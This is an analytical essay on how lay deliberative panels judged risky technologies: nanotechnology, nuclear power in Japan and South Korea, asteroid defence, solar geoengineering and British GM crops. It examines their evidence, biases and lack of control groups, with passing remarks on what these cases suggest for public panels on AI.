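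The members had clearly learned something, but neither score predicted what they thought or how their views changed. Cobb plausibly suggests that the questions had no logical bearing on the opinions. One question was what a "transhumanist" is, and knowing the answer doesn't give anyone a reason to support or oppose a brain implant. A more useful test would have covered what the evidence on safety showed and what its limits were.

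Cobb then looked for group polarization, in which each group's average opinion moves further in the direction it already leaned and its members' answers become more alike. He scored opinions from 1 to 3, with 2 as neutral. On risks and benefits, only the Arizona group moved further in its original direction, from 2.1 to 2.3, a change small enough to be chance. The Colorado group crossed neutral, from 1.8 to 2.2. Answers became more varied at five of the six sites. Four groups that began hopeful became slightly more so, but none of these changes was statistically significant.

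Cobb's evidence is too thin to support his conclusion that he can rule out social pressure. Between 6 and 14 people answered at each site, and many had no opinion at the start. The Californian group's initial average for worry came from three people. The test also detects only movement towards the view that most members already held, so it would miss a group that followed one confident member or a facilitator.

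In private questionnaires, about 90 percent of members agreed that their group's report reflected their own preferences, and 81 percent endorsed almost every major point in it. Powell and colleagues interviewed the Madison members and found that everyone whose answers they could analyse had felt heard and comfortable in the face-to-face meetings, but some had kept strong opinions to themselves to avoid conflict or save time.

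Cobb warns that the groups may have avoided polarization because few members had strong views about enhancement beforehand. People now have much more experience with AI than Americans in 2008 had with nanotechnology, so a panel on AI might behave differently.

### Questions that moderators turned away

The online sessions went less well. Members at nearly every site raised pollution, workers' exposure and other health risks, more than 40 times in two sessions, but the moderators repeatedly ruled these subjects off topic. When one moderator said that stain-resistant trousers were outside the discussion, a Madison member replied that more than 400 products using nanotechnology were already on sale in the United States. A Native American member from Tempe asked how her people could keep nanotechnology out of their hospitals if they believed it harmed the planet. After further exchanges with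 the moderators, she wrote that she gave up trying to explain.

The software made it easier to keep control of the discussion. It allowed only some members to write at any moment while the rest watched, as Laurent (2009) explains in *Replicating participatory devices*. Powell and colleagues asked the national organisers why they had excluded environmental and health risks and received no reply. The three researchers had worked at the Madison site and interviewed only its members, but the online transcripts support their account.

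These rulings probably affected what the surveys measured. One Madison member had accepted an expert's assurance that scientists were taking care of safety, but became much more cautious after reading about the risks online just before the last session. Only three of the six final reports mentioned the environment. With a broader agenda, members might have ended up more worried.

### Without a control group

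Cobb calls the forum "quasi-experimental" because nobody randomly assigned people to attend or stay away. The members might have changed their answers because of the discussion, the briefing, the news that month, conversations with friends or being asked the same thing twice. Some comparisons also use answers from 85 people before the forum but only about 70 afterwards. Nearly all the members who gave no second answers were white, and they tended to be richer and better educated, so their absence could explain part of the apparent change.

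A national poll in 2008 shows how much difference information can make without any deliberation. Hart Research Associates asked American adults about the risks and benefits of nanotechnology, gave them some information and asked again. Priest and Greenhalgh (2011), in *Nanotechnology as an experiment in democracy*, report the results, which appear here beside the forum's:

| View | Forum, before | Forum, after | Poll, before | Poll, after |
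|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks exceed benefits | 6% | 28% | 6% | 23% |
| Risks and benefits about equal | 16% | 23% | 25% | 38% |
| Benefits exceed risks | 23% | 46% | 20% | 30% |
| No opinion | 55% | 3% | 48% | 9% |

The two groups answered different questions, since the poll was about nanotechnology in general. But the share who saw greater risks rose nearly as much after a few minutes of information as after a month of reading and discussion. The briefing alone might have caused much of the forum's effect. Dan Kahan and his colleagues studied this more directly by giving some people information about nanotechnology and others none.

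Priest and Greenhalgh followed people in South Carolina who did not deliberate, surveying them four times between 2007 and 2009. They recruited 76 people through business clubs, churches, an environmental group, a day care centre and a cancer charity. The participants never met as a panel, and the researchers told them little beyond a basic definition of nanotechnology. Only 34 completed all four surveys. None of their 22 ratings of benefits, risks and the need for regulation changed by a statistically significant amount. The biggest shift was in the expected benefit to food and farming, which rose from 3.53 to 4.03 out of 5.

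With only 34 people, the study could easily have missed a real change. Those who stayed tended to be richer and better educated, and the long interviews at the start may have helped them settle their views early. Even so, the results make it less likely that news coverage caused the forum's large shifts, because these participants lived through the same period and changed little.

The study also shows that a single follow-up survey can mislead. *Risk Perceptions Starting to Shift?* (Priest, Greenhalgh and Kramer, 2010), published after the second survey, reported that the panel's views were beginning to diverge from those of a group of 177 experts, particularly about risks to society. Among the people who stayed to the end, average concern about risk rose from 2.98 to 3.23 out of 5 between the first two surveys, then fell to 2.99 and ended at 3.16. The national forum surveyed its members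 only once afterwards, soon after they finished their reports, so its results cannot show whether their new worries lasted.

The forum's members were also volunteers. Nine percent were Republicans, compared with 27 percent of Americans, and 31 percent had been to graduate school, compared with 9 percent of Americans. The organisers tried to recruit more Republicans and failed. This imbalance matters more for predicting what the whole country would conclude than for measuring how members changed, but people with different politics might also respond differently to the same briefing.

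Hamlett and Cobb had another conflict of interest, because they developed the forum's format, helped run the forum and then judged its success. Laurent heard Hamlett tell colleagues in 2007 that the project would produce publications. The official report ends with the assertion that the members were not "hysterical". Several Madison members felt the event was mainly an experiment on them.

Commercial organisers can have similar incentives. The polling company Ifop, which helped run a nanotechnology conference for the Paris region, also sold such events to drug companies. One of its staff told Laurent that clients had been nervous at first but now knew they would get sensible results.

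Cobb's later paper is candid about the forum's limits. He reports that knowledge did not explain opinions, and that members finished less confident that they could influence government. He attributes this drop to the forum's lack of a link to policy-makers. He also asks whether cheaper methods would work as well.

### Smaller panels

None of the smaller exercises offers comparable survey evidence, but they show how judgments varied with the question and the use. The Madison Area Citizen Consensus Conference (2005) brought 13 people together on three Sundays in April 2005, with seven specialists to answer their questions. Its report recommended more research, but also that products be "kept off the market until more is known" about their effects. It recommended requiring producers to prove that their products were safe and to repeat their tests whenever they added nanomaterials to an existing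 product.

The demand for new tests is well reasoned, since a substance that is harmless in larger pieces may be harmful as tiny particles. The ban is less well reasoned, because the panel did not specify how much evidence would be enough to lift it. A panel that wanted to hold back an AI model until it was "safe" would also leave unclear how much evidence would be enough to release it.

NanoJury UK, which met the same year, was less restrictive. Greenpeace and a Cambridge nanotechnology researcher proposed it, and Newcastle University ran it in West Yorkshire. According to Singh's *The UK Nanojury as 'upstream' public engagement*, the 25 jurors spent six weeks on a topic of their own, the exclusion of young people, and six on nanotechnology. They helped find witnesses for the first topic, but the organisers chose all the witnesses for the second.

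The jury saw promise in medicine and renewable energy and wanted better labelling and safety testing. According to the Foresight Institute's *Nanojury UK verdict overall positive*, it did not endorse calls for a temporary ban while scientists learned more. Four jurors presented some of the recommendations in London that September and said that learning more had not made them more negative, according to NanoJury UK (2005). This is weaker evidence than a survey, because it relies on the memories of a few people keen enough to travel. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon, in *Reflecting upon the UK's Citizens' Jury on Nanotechnologies*, call the recommendations balanced and tell scientists and businesses they need not fear such exercises.

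Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment held a consumer conference in 2006 on nanotechnology in food, cosmetics and textiles. Its 16 members wanted clear labelling and more research on risks, and were most cautious about food.

Pidgeon, Harthorn and colleagues (2009), in *Deliberating the risks of nanotechnologies for energy and health applications*, compared uses more systematically. They ran four simultaneous workshops in Santa Barbara and Cardiff, some on energy and some on health. In both countries, Scientist Live reports, participants saw energy uses as unproblematic but thought health uses raised moral dilemmas. The British participants mentioned past failures such as mad cow disease more often, but responses differed less between countries than between uses.

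Harthorn explained that people who thought new energy technology was urgently needed saw more benefit and less risk in it, whatever the materials involved. The need for clean energy is a good reason to accept a risk, but it does not make a particle less toxic. If participants believed the danger was smaller, they were letting a value affect a factual judgment. Panels on AI could make the same mistake if they judged a model safer because it might cure diseases.

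### What nanotechnology went on to do

Most of the fictional scenarios in the 2008 briefing have not come true. Surgeons have given brain implants to small numbers of paralysed people, but nobody sells a chip that teaches its owner overnight. The panel members' doubts about such devices remain largely untested.

The subjects that moderators had turned away soon became more important. *Nanotechnology-Related Environment, Health, and Safety Research* (Schmidt, 2009) reports that companies had already sold an estimated $147 billion of products containing nanomaterials in 2007. Researchers had found that some nanoparticles enter cells and can cause inflammation. In January 2009, less than a year after the forum, Canada announced that companies would have to disclose information about the nanomaterials they used, and California took a similar step. *Translating Scientific Advances in the AOP Framework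 to Decision Making for Nanomaterials* (2020) describes workshops in 2018 and 2019 where specialists were still developing ways to assess the risks. Since 2013 the European Union has required cosmetics companies to label nanomaterials, as several panels had wanted for consumer products. In 2022 it banned the white pigment titanium dioxide, which contains some nanoparticles, from food because its food safety agency could not rule out damage to DNA.

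No large disaster has followed, and the benefits have been considerable. The mRNA vaccines against Covid-19, for example, use tiny fat particles to carry their contents into cells. A ban like the one the Madison panel wanted might have delayed useful products, depending on how much evidence regulators demanded. But slow harm from particles could be hard to detect, so the lack of a disaster does not prove the panel was wrong to worry. Priest and Greenhalgh feared that regulators would do too little because hardly anyone was pressing them to act.

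## Panels on rare disasters: nuclear accidents, asteroids and solar geoengineering

A few deliberations came closer than the nanotechnology panels to addressing a small chance of an enormous loss. Japan and South Korea each held a national poll on nuclear power, two forums in the United States considered asteroids that might hit the Earth, and British researchers asked members of the public about deliberately cooling the planet. This evidence is thin because only the asteroid forums varied the probability of a disaster to see whether people's answers changed, and the lowest probability they used was 10 percent.

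### Japan, 2012

In March 2011 a tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant. Three reactors melted down and more than 100,000 people left their homes. The government reconsidered its energy policy, and in the summer of 2012 it asked the public whether nuclear power should supply zero, 15 percent, or 20 to 25 percent of Japan's electricity in 2030. The share in 2010 had been 26 percent (The Japan Times, 2012).

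Besides holding hearings and inviting written comments, the government commissioned a deliberative poll. *Nuclear Energy Policy and the National Deliberative Poll* (2014) reports that James Fishkin, who developed the method, called it the first that any government had commissioned before a national decision. A team under Yasunori Sone, a political scientist at Keio University, telephoned 6,849 voters in July. Of these, 285 came to Tokyo on 4 and 5 August, according to the news report *Support for nuke-free Japan rises to 47% after voter discussions*. They spent six hours in all talking in groups of about 15 and questioning experts in plenary sessions, according to Eco-Business' *Deliberative opinion poll conducted on future energy choices*.

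The participants scored each option out of 10 three times, first by telephone, then on arrival and again after the discussions. The share who preferred the zero option rose from about 33 percent to 41 and then 47 percent. PA Times' *Energy Solutions* reports that the 15 percent option lost one percentage point and the highest option stayed at 13 percent. About a quarter of the participants had no single favourite at the end.

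Participants put safety first, and they trusted no authority on the main points, not even nuclear specialists. This distrust helps explain the result, because people who think nobody can vouch for an estimate of reactor risk have a reason to prefer the option that depends on it least. But ending nuclear power also meant burning more coal and gas for years, and air pollution from coal kills people even when there is no accident. The poll did not test how participants would weigh a rare disaster against that steady harm.

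### South Korea, 2017

President Moon Jae-in had said he would cancel two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, that were under construction on the south-east coast. Work stopped in the summer of 2017, when the reactors were 29.5 percent complete and had cost 1.6 trillion won, or about $1.4 billion, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Moon left the final decision to public deliberation.

An independent committee interviewed 20,006 people by telephone and invited 500 of them to take part, chosen to match the larger group in age, sex and initial opinion. According to Participedia, 478 came to an orientation in September and 471 stayed to the end. They received a 70-page sourcebook with two chapters by the committee and one by each side of the dispute. After a month of study, they met for three days in October.

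In the final vote, 59.5 percent favored finishing the reactors and 40.5 percent favored abandoning them. The committee named a stable power supply as a main reason, according to VnExpress' *S.Korea survey backs restarting construction of 2 nuclear reactors*. Its chairman said that many people in their twenties and thirties had changed their minds, according to Jung (2017) in *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project*.

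### Did the two countries move in opposite directions?

The bare results suggest that deliberation turned the Japanese against nuclear power and the Koreans towards it. The earlier surveys in each country tell a more complicated story. The Korean committee ran four rounds, and the table shows three of them:

| Answer | By telephone | On arrival at the final event | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: no nuclear power in 2030 | 33% | 41% | 47% |
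| South Korea: finish the reactors | 37% | 45% | 57% |
| South Korea: abandon the reactors | 28% | 31% | 39% |
| South Korea: undecided | 36% | 25% | 3% |

The Korean figures for the end differ slightly from the final vote because they come from a question that still allowed people to be undecided. Undecided people who chose a side split roughly in proportion to each side's initial support. Some individuals switched sides, but among Koreans with an opinion, the share who wanted to finish the reactors rose only from 57 percent at the start to 59 percent at the end. The balance shifted more in Japan, where the share choosing zero rose from about 52 to 62 percent among people with one favourite option.

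The Korean members also answered a broader question about what the country should do about nuclear power in general. Power Magazine reported that 53.2 percent wanted less of it, 35.5 percent the same amount and 9.7 percent more. Since 59.5 percent voted to finish the reactors, at least one member in eight must have wanted both to finish them and to rely less on nuclear power afterwards. This broader question is the closest to the one the Japanese answered, and both groups leaned towards less nuclear power, although the Japanese went further.

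The remaining difference may partly reflect how recent the Fukushima accident was, since the Japanese poll came 17 months after it and the Korean one more than six years after. But the accident explains where the Japanese started better than it explains their rise of 14 points, because everyone who answered the telephone survey already knew about it. Eight of the 14 points came before the discussions in Tokyo began, when participants had only the briefing material and the news. The news that summer included weekly protests outside the prime minister's office, which drew around 100,000 people by the organisers' estimates (White, 2015, *Japan's 2012 National Debate on Energy and Environment Policy*). Koreans also had a recent reason for alarm. In September 2016 the strongest earthquake since Korean measurements began struck near Gyeongju, a short distance from the reactors.

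Sunk costs probably mattered in Korea. They are no reason in themselves to continue, but a partly built reactor does change the choice, since the remaining money buys a whole power station. The local economy also depended on construction, and a study published by IDE-JETRO in 2018 gives both this and the work already done as reasons why opinion was split before the deliberation. Nobody asked the Korean members whether they would have started the same two reactors from nothing, but their preference for less nuclear power suggests that many would have said no.

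The options could also have shaped the answers. White reports that a network of Japanese anti-nuclear groups suspected the government of offering a choice of three figures so that people would settle on the middle one. If that was the plan, it failed, because the middle option ended with about 16 percent support. The Korean final vote had no middle option, such as finishing only one reactor, so people who liked nuclear power had to vote the same way as people who only objected to wasting the construction already done.

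Unbalanced briefing is the least convincing explanation. The Korean sourcebook gave both sides the same space, and the members still voted against the president's known wishes. The result in Japan also surprised officials, who had expected most people to want to keep some nuclear power, according to the news analysis *Support for nuke-free Japan defies government calculations*. The weakness of the Japanese process was haste. The government published its programme for the national debate only three days before the debate began, and six hours is little time to learn about an energy system.

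Neither poll shows how people respond to a small probability. Both found that safety, trust and the power supply mattered a lot to participants, but neither told different groups different probabilities of a meltdown. A participant who put the chance of an accident at 1 in 100 could have given the same answers, for the same stated reasons, as one who put it at 1 in a million.

### Asteroid forums in Phoenix and Boston, 2014

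NASA did vary the probabilities when it held two one-day forums in November 2014 with ECAST, a network of universities and science museums. The forums drew 98 people in Phoenix and 88 in Boston, and Tomblin, Worthington and colleagues (2015) describe them in *Informing NASA's Asteroid Initiative*. The organisers matched the participants to each state's population and limited the number of space enthusiasts. People sat at tables of six to eight with a facilitator, watched short films and put questions to NASA's specialists.

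Participants first discussed how to find dangerous asteroids. They could keep the existing telescopes for $10–20 million a year, expand the ground network for about $50 million a year over several decades, or launch space telescopes for up to $500 million each. Space telescopes were the first choice of 88 percent.

Tomblin and colleagues found little sign that participants had calculated the costs carefully. Of the 27 tables, 18 mentioned cost in their written plans, but none repeated the briefing's figures and only three doubted that the money would be available. Calculating the totals would have strengthened the participants' case for space telescopes. The briefing cards called these the most expensive option, but two would cost about $1 billion before running costs, while the alternative at $50 million a year for 30 years would cost $1.5 billion. One participant in Phoenix came close to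 this point when she argued that the real waste would be paying for a system less likely to work.

### How votes changed with the odds

In the next session, participants considered what to do about an asteroid heading for Earth. They could choose as many methods as they liked from a kinetic impactor (a spacecraft that rams the asteroid to change its path), a gravity tractor (a spacecraft that flies beside the asteroid for years and pulls it aside with its own slight gravity), a nuclear explosion, civil defence (warning people and preparing for the impact) and doing nothing. Everyone first considered a small asteroid four years away. Half then considered one that could devastate a continent, and the other half one that could threaten the whole world.

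| Threat | Chance of impact | Nuclear explosion | Kinetic impactor | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–100 metres, 4 years away | 75% | 57% | 67% | 4% |
| 25–100 metres, 4 years away | 25% | 41% | 62% | 6% |
| 500–1,000 metres, 4 years away | 75% | 86% | 42% | 5% |
| Continental damage, 20 years away | 50% | 73% | 60% | 2% |
| Continental damage, 20 years away | 10% | 41% | 49% | 21% |
| Global damage, 20 years away | 50% | 75% | 44% | 6% |
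| Global damage, 20 years away | 10% | 70% | 48% | 6% |
| Global damage, 50–100 years away | 10% | 39% | 43% | 15% |

These votes are the best direct evidence on how a lay panel uses probabilities, and they are fairly encouraging. When the asteroid was larger, many people switched from the impactor to the nuclear explosion, which makes sense because ramming deflects a heavier object less. When a continental impact was less likely, support for the nuclear option fell by 32 points and many more people were content to wait. Waiting is sensible when the impact is 20 years away, because astronomers can measure the orbit better in the meantime. For the distant threats, participants' most common written suggestion was to study the asteroid more.

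For the global threat, the difference between 10 and 50 percent hardly mattered to participants. This could equally reflect probability neglect or good judgment. If an impact killed all of the roughly 7 billion people then alive, a 10 percent chance would mean 700 million expected deaths. A 50 percent chance of a disaster that killed 500 million would mean 250 million. Someone who would use every available method to prevent the smaller expected loss would have no reason to do less against the larger one. Only a much lower probability, such as 1 in 10,000, could distinguish between the two explanations, and the forums did not test one.

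The order of the questions also makes the comparison harder to interpret. People with the continental asteroid heard 50 percent and then 10 percent, so the threat seemed to shrink. People with the global asteroid heard 10 percent and then 50 percent, and those who had already chosen the nuclear option had no stronger option to move to. After each change, the facilitators also asked whether it altered people's recommendations, which drew attention to the number. In the insurance study that Sunstein describes, where people paid the same to avoid very different risks, each person saw only one figure. The forums suggest that people respond to probabilities better when they can compare several, which any panel's organisers could easily arrange.

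The figures were also far higher than those for real asteroids. In February 2025 astronomers briefly put the chance that an asteroid called 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth at about 3 percent, a record for an object of its size, before further observations showed that it posed no significant danger. A range of 10 to 75 percent tests whether people can weigh a serious threat, but not whether they can tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million. This may still be useful for AI, because some specialists' estimates of disaster fall in the same range.

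### The reasons people gave

Participants did little calculation in their written reasons. Tomblin and colleagues found that people cited the odds mostly as a reason to prepare several methods at once. One wrote, "Even a 10% probability is significant." Another thought that a lower chance of impact made the chosen strategy "even more certain", and seems to have confused the chance that the asteroid hits with the chance that the defence works.

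The researchers also list as a misunderstanding a participant's remark that combining three methods would raise the chance of success, since none was certain to work. The participant was right. If each method has a 50 percent chance and they fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.875

or 87.5 percent. The reasoning breaks down only if the methods interfere with each other or share a cause of failure, such as a faulty rocket.

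Participants were better at imagining how a plan might go wrong. In their reasons for the four-year scenarios, they raised 28 kinds of concern, 18 of which were not on the briefing cards. They asked what would happen if a rocket carrying a nuclear device failed at launch, if an explosion only partly worked, or if the asteroid turned out to be a loose pile of rubble. A varied group ought to be good at this. A few concerns were mistaken. Some people feared that radioactive debris would fall to Earth, although NASA's specialists had explained that an explosion far out in space would not cause this.

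David Gamez, who took part in Phoenix, had that worry but gave it up during the discussion. In Issues in Science and Technology's *How Would You Defend the Planet From Asteroids?* he recalls that everyone else wanted to use a nuclear weapon and teased him for "starting to finally come around". The group moved him towards the specialists' view, but it might have done so just as easily if the specialists had been wrong.

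A minority cared more about the method than the odds. Some refused the nuclear option for ethical and political reasons, even against an asteroid that could end civilisation, and others accepted it only as a last resort. This is a value judgment rather than a failure to understand the numbers, but anyone who holds it has to accept a greater risk of the worst outcome.

### Whom they trusted, and what experts thought

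When participants considered asteroid detection, 61 percent approved of a partnership led by the United States and 57 percent of an international consortium that included NASA. Approval was 35 percent for private industry and 28 percent for NASA working alone. After participants worked through the impact scenarios, approval of the consortium rose to between 62 and 76 percent, while approval of private industry fell as low as 10 percent. The prospect of using nuclear weapons probably explains much of the shift. Of the 27 written reasons that mentioned who should be in charge, 26 concerned the nuclear option, and most of these raised the danger of conflict between countries.

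Years later, Sue Hakala, another Phoenix participant, told Issues in Science and Technology that every table had wanted NASA to do the job. She was right about the distrust of private companies, but the votes are better evidence than her recollection, and in the deflection votes no more than 18 percent approved of NASA acting alone.

No group of specialists voted on the same scenarios, so there is no expert ranking to compare directly with the participants' choices. The closest thing to an expert benchmark is the participants' briefing, which ECAST prepared with NASA's help. According to the briefing, a nuclear explosion might be the only method that would work on the largest asteroids, and a gravity tractor might fail on anything wider than 500 metres. Most participants' choices followed this advice, but between 18 and 26 percent chose the gravity tractor against a global threat 20 years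 away, from an asteroid at least a kilometre wide.

NASA also asked for advice on a separate mission to bring part of an asteroid into orbit around the Moon. Participants preferred taking a boulder from a large asteroid to capturing a whole small one, by 76 to 24 percent. Lindley Johnson, NASA's planetary defence officer, said he had expected them to choose the boulder because it was the more logical approach. But the briefing had described that option as more useful for defending the Earth, so the participants' agreement with experts who helped write it is weak evidence that they reasoned independently.

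People who had not deliberated gave a different answer on nuclear weapons in a later survey by Melamed, Rao and colleagues (2023), published in *Popular Impact*. Respondents in the United States and Britain judged hypothetical missions, and preferred kinetic impactors to nuclear explosives and missions by several countries to missions by one. The difference may come from the forum's discussions, or from the larger asteroids it considered and its rule that people could choose several methods. By 2023 NASA had also shown that an impactor could work, by ramming a small asteroid called Dimorphos in September 2022.

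In the survey, people who knew how rarely asteroids strike began with less support for spending on asteroid defence than people who exaggerated the threat, so the perceived chance of a strike did influence what people wanted. Support then rose during the survey as respondents learned more, even though they recognised that impacts are very rare.

### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, for instance by spraying fine particles into the stratosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. It might limit global warming quickly, but it might also disrupt the rains that farmers depend on. If a world that relied on it suddenly stopped, the suppressed warming would return within a few years. There are no past cases from which to estimate the chance of such a failure.

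In 2010 Britain's Natural Environment Research Council commissioned a public dialogue on solar geoengineering and other ways of altering the climate, including removing carbon dioxide from the air. Ipsos' *Experiment Earth?* reports that 85 people met in three groups, each for two events, and that scientists joined the discussions. Some participants returned for a later event. Participants tended to judge the methods by whether people could control and reverse them, and by how natural they seemed. On those grounds they preferred removing carbon dioxide to reflecting sunlight.

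The participants' main condition was that geoengineering should accompany cuts in emissions, not replace them. The organisers presented this as evidence against the common worry that the prospect of a technical remedy would weaken public support for cutting emissions. The evidence is weak, since 85 people in a workshop can easily say they want both, and it shows little about what governments would do once they had a cheaper way to cool the planet. The dialogue also considered geoengineering on its own, whereas researchers who ran later workshops deliberately included other responses to climate change.

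In 2011, British scientists on a project called SPICE wanted to test equipment by pumping water up a hose to a balloon one kilometre high. The research councils paused the test to consider its wider implications and asked for public workshops, which Parkhill and Pidgeon (2011) reported in *Public engagement on geoengineering research*. Almost all participants were willing to let the test go ahead, but very few were comfortable with ever putting particles into the stratosphere. Participants asked who would control the technology and what international rules would govern it.

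Spraying a little water from a balloon was almost harmless, so calculating the risks of the test alone would have left very little to discuss. The participants instead considered what the test might lead to. That is a reasonable way to judge a first step towards something hard to undo, provided people can say which later step they fear and how they would stop before it. Otherwise the same argument would rule out nearly all research, including research that might show a technology is too dangerous to use.

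## Comparisons and experiments that isolate the effect of deliberation

A panel may reach a cautious verdict for reasons that have little to do with its discussions. Its members may have been worried before they arrived, the briefing may have alarmed them, or the organisers may have chosen a question that suited their funders. To find out what the deliberation contributed, researchers have to compare the panel with groups that each differ from it in only one respect.

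| Possible reason for the panel's answer | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| The kind of people who took part | A random sample answering the same questions |
| Events in the news | Similar people who stayed at home, surveyed on the same dates |
| The briefing | People who read it but never met |
| The other members of the group | Random assignment to groups with different mixtures of opinion |
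| The sponsor | A second panel on the same question that somebody else pays for and runs |

Suppose the share of panel members who think a technology is too dangerous rises from 40 to 60 percent. Over the same weeks, a scandal in the news raises the share from 40 to 52 percent among similar people who stayed at home. The effect of attending is the difference between the two changes:

(60 − 40) − (52 − 40) = 8 percentage points

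Most of the rise would have happened anyway. The remaining 8 points combine the effects of reading the briefing, hearing the experts and talking to other members. Separating these effects would take more groups.

Hardly any panel on a risky technology has had more than one of these comparisons. Sponsors almost never pay for a rival panel, so the evidence about their influence is indirect. Governments paid for the panels on nuclear waste in South Australia and on reactors in South Korea, and both panels voted against what the leaders seemed to want. That makes crude manipulation unlikely in those two cases, though a sponsor can still influence the answer by choosing the question.

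### Britain's national debate on GM crops

In 2003 the British government had to decide whether to let farmers grow GM crops commercially. An advisory commission had recommended a public debate first, and the government paid for one called GM Nation?, which an independent board ran from 3 June to 18 July.

Anyone could take part. The organisers held six large public meetings, and local councils and voluntary groups held several hundred more. People could also fill in a form with 13 questions about their attitudes, on paper or online, and 36,553 did so (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005, *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*).

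The organisers knew that open meetings attract people with strong views, so they also recruited 77 people in ten small groups to find out what a "silent majority" might think. *Consulting citizens* (Lezaun and Soneryd, 2007) reports that the organisers turned away anyone who had worked in biotechnology, gene research, journalism, market research or campaigning in the previous five years, and accepted farmers only if they professed a completely open mind. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, and members filled in the form at both meetings. In between, they read what they liked and kept diaries.

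Rowe and his colleagues, who evaluated the debate, added a third set of answers. They had the polling company MORI interview a representative sample of 1,363 people at home between 19 July and 12 September.

The forms suggested overwhelming rejection. *Most Britons oppose GM crops*, a news report reposted by the campaign group GMWatch, says that 54 percent never wanted GM crops grown in Britain, while 86 percent were not happy to eat GM food and 8 percent were happy to eat it. When MORI's interviewers asked a similar question about eating GM food, 46 percent were unhappy and 28 percent were happy. Ipsos' *GM Food* records that when asked about GM food in general, 36 percent opposed it, 13 percent supported it and 39 percent did neither.

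Collecting more forms would not have closed this gap. For 46 percent of the public to supply 86 percent of the forms, they only had to be about seven times as likely as everyone else to fill one in:

(7.2 × 46) / (7.2 × 46 + 54) ≈ 0.86

The answer is the same whether there are 300 forms or 3 million. A difference of that size is believable. Coghlan (2003) reports in *UK public strongly rejects GM foods* that observers at the meetings counted five opponents for every person who was neutral or in favour, and that anti-GM groups had urged their members to attend.

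Timing might explain some of the difference. Opposition to GM food was already falling, from 56 percent in February to 46 percent in late June, so the public was somewhat more hostile when people filled in the forms than when MORI surveyed it later. But only 25 percent were strongly opposed in June, while more than half of the forms rejected GM crops permanently.

The survey still found widespread concern about GM, with 85 percent of respondents thinking that people did not know enough about its long-term effects on health and 63 percent worrying about the environment. Yet 44 percent thought some GM crops could benefit the environment, so many people must have seen both risks and benefits. *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making* (Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues, 2005) concludes that considerable ambivalence existed alongside outright opposition, and recommends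 that organisers include a representative survey whenever they want to measure wider attitudes. In FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report*, Pidgeon says that the survey and the debate broadly agreed on how widespread concern was, but that outright opposition was probably lower than the debate suggested.

Lezaun and Soneryd object to how the organisers ranked these groups. The board assumed that GM food mattered little in most people's lives, and then treated anyone who turned up to discuss it as untypical. By that reasoning, they argue, the most valuable citizen is someone who takes no part in politics. The survey partly supports them, since 56 percent of people said they were very or fairly interested in GM food. But 71 percent had never heard of the debate, and the difference between the forms and the survey does not depend on the board's assumption. Campaigners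 have a right to be heard in a public debate, but their numbers at meetings don't measure how many people agree with them.

### How the recruited groups moved

Between their two meetings, the 77 recruits became more worried about all the risks most often associated with GM crops, and fewer answered "don't know". They also became readier to accept some benefits, especially in medicine and for developing countries. The more they read, the more convinced they were that nobody knew enough about the effects on health. Some, however, became more favourable to the crops. On the whole, the recruits wanted the government to hold the crops back until there were more trials, firm regulation and proof of a benefit to society, whereas most people who filled in the forms wanted a permanent ban.

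This counts against the idea, common among officials at the time, that people opposed GM crops because they did not understand them. But the groups are weak evidence about the effect of deliberation, because a percentage from 77 people has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, even with a random sample.

The organisers also called the groups a "control", which was misleading because a control group does not receive the treatment, and these groups deliberated. In a letter to Nature, the psychologists Campbell and Townsend objected to how the organisers had used the groups to show that the open debate was representative. According to the Open University, the organisers replied by playing down this use and stressing that the groups showed how views changed over two weeks.

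National polls are a rough substitute for a control group. Between late June and late summer, opposition to GM food fell by 10 points, and the share of people who were neutral or had no answer rose from 40 to 50 percent. The recruits instead became more definite in their views and more worried, so the national trend probably did not cause their change.

Their reading could have caused the change, though. According to Coghlan, most of them relied on second-hand accounts of research, often from people with a stake in the dispute, and did not check them. Their views could therefore reflect what British newspapers and websites were publishing that summer. The groups spent two weeks reading and only two sessions talking, and nobody recruited a similar set of people to read without meeting.

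Better planning could have filled this gap. The board had no money for its own evaluation, so Rowe and his colleagues offered to do one for free. They received the board's final list of objectives only after the first preparatory workshop. Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues blame the debate's flaws partly on shortages of time and money, political pressure, and a lack of people who knew how to design such an exercise.

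### Panels and governments in six countries

Dryzek, Goodin and colleagues (2009), in *Promethean Elites Encounter Precautionary Publics*, compared lay panels on GM food in France, the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and Switzerland, using consensus conferences where they could to keep the format similar. The panels' recommendations were almost always more precautionary than the outlook of the governing elites, though these precautionary recommendations included both the French panel's conditions and the Australian panel's call to halt new releases. They call the elites' outlook "Promethean", after the Titan in Greek myth who stole fire for humanity, meaning that it relies on technology to solve problems and create wealth.

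Dryzek and colleagues attribute the difference between panels and governments to their positions, not to ignorance on either side. In Dryzek's wider work on environmental politics, governments depend on economic growth for tax revenue and votes, so they are reluctant to slow a profitable technology. Panel members don't have this responsibility, so they can simply ask whether the technology is safe and who needs it. Dryzek and colleagues use Denmark to show how elites can become less Promethean when they adopt ecological modernisation, the idea that protecting the environment can be good for the economy. If caution no longer threatens growth, a government has less reason to resist it.

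This is plausible, but comparing panels with elites, rather than with similar citizens who did not deliberate, does not isolate the effect of deliberation. Only 13 percent of the British public supported GM food in 2003, so a random group of Britons would probably have been more cautious than their ministers without discussing anything.

The choice of topics could also produce the pattern. Governments tend to convene panels when they want to go ahead with a technology and the public is resisting. They have little reason to convene one on a technology that everybody likes, or on one that the public wants and officials are holding back. If researchers study only disputes in which officials favor the technology more than the public does, they will keep finding that citizens are more cautious.

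The last rival explanation is that the panels bore none of the drawbacks of caution. A panel that asks for more research and stricter labels does not pay for them, and nobody can identify who would have benefited from a crop that farmers never planted. Panels may be less cautious when the drawbacks are easier to see. Refusing burial was not a safe option for the British and French panels on radioactive waste, and they accepted it with conditions.

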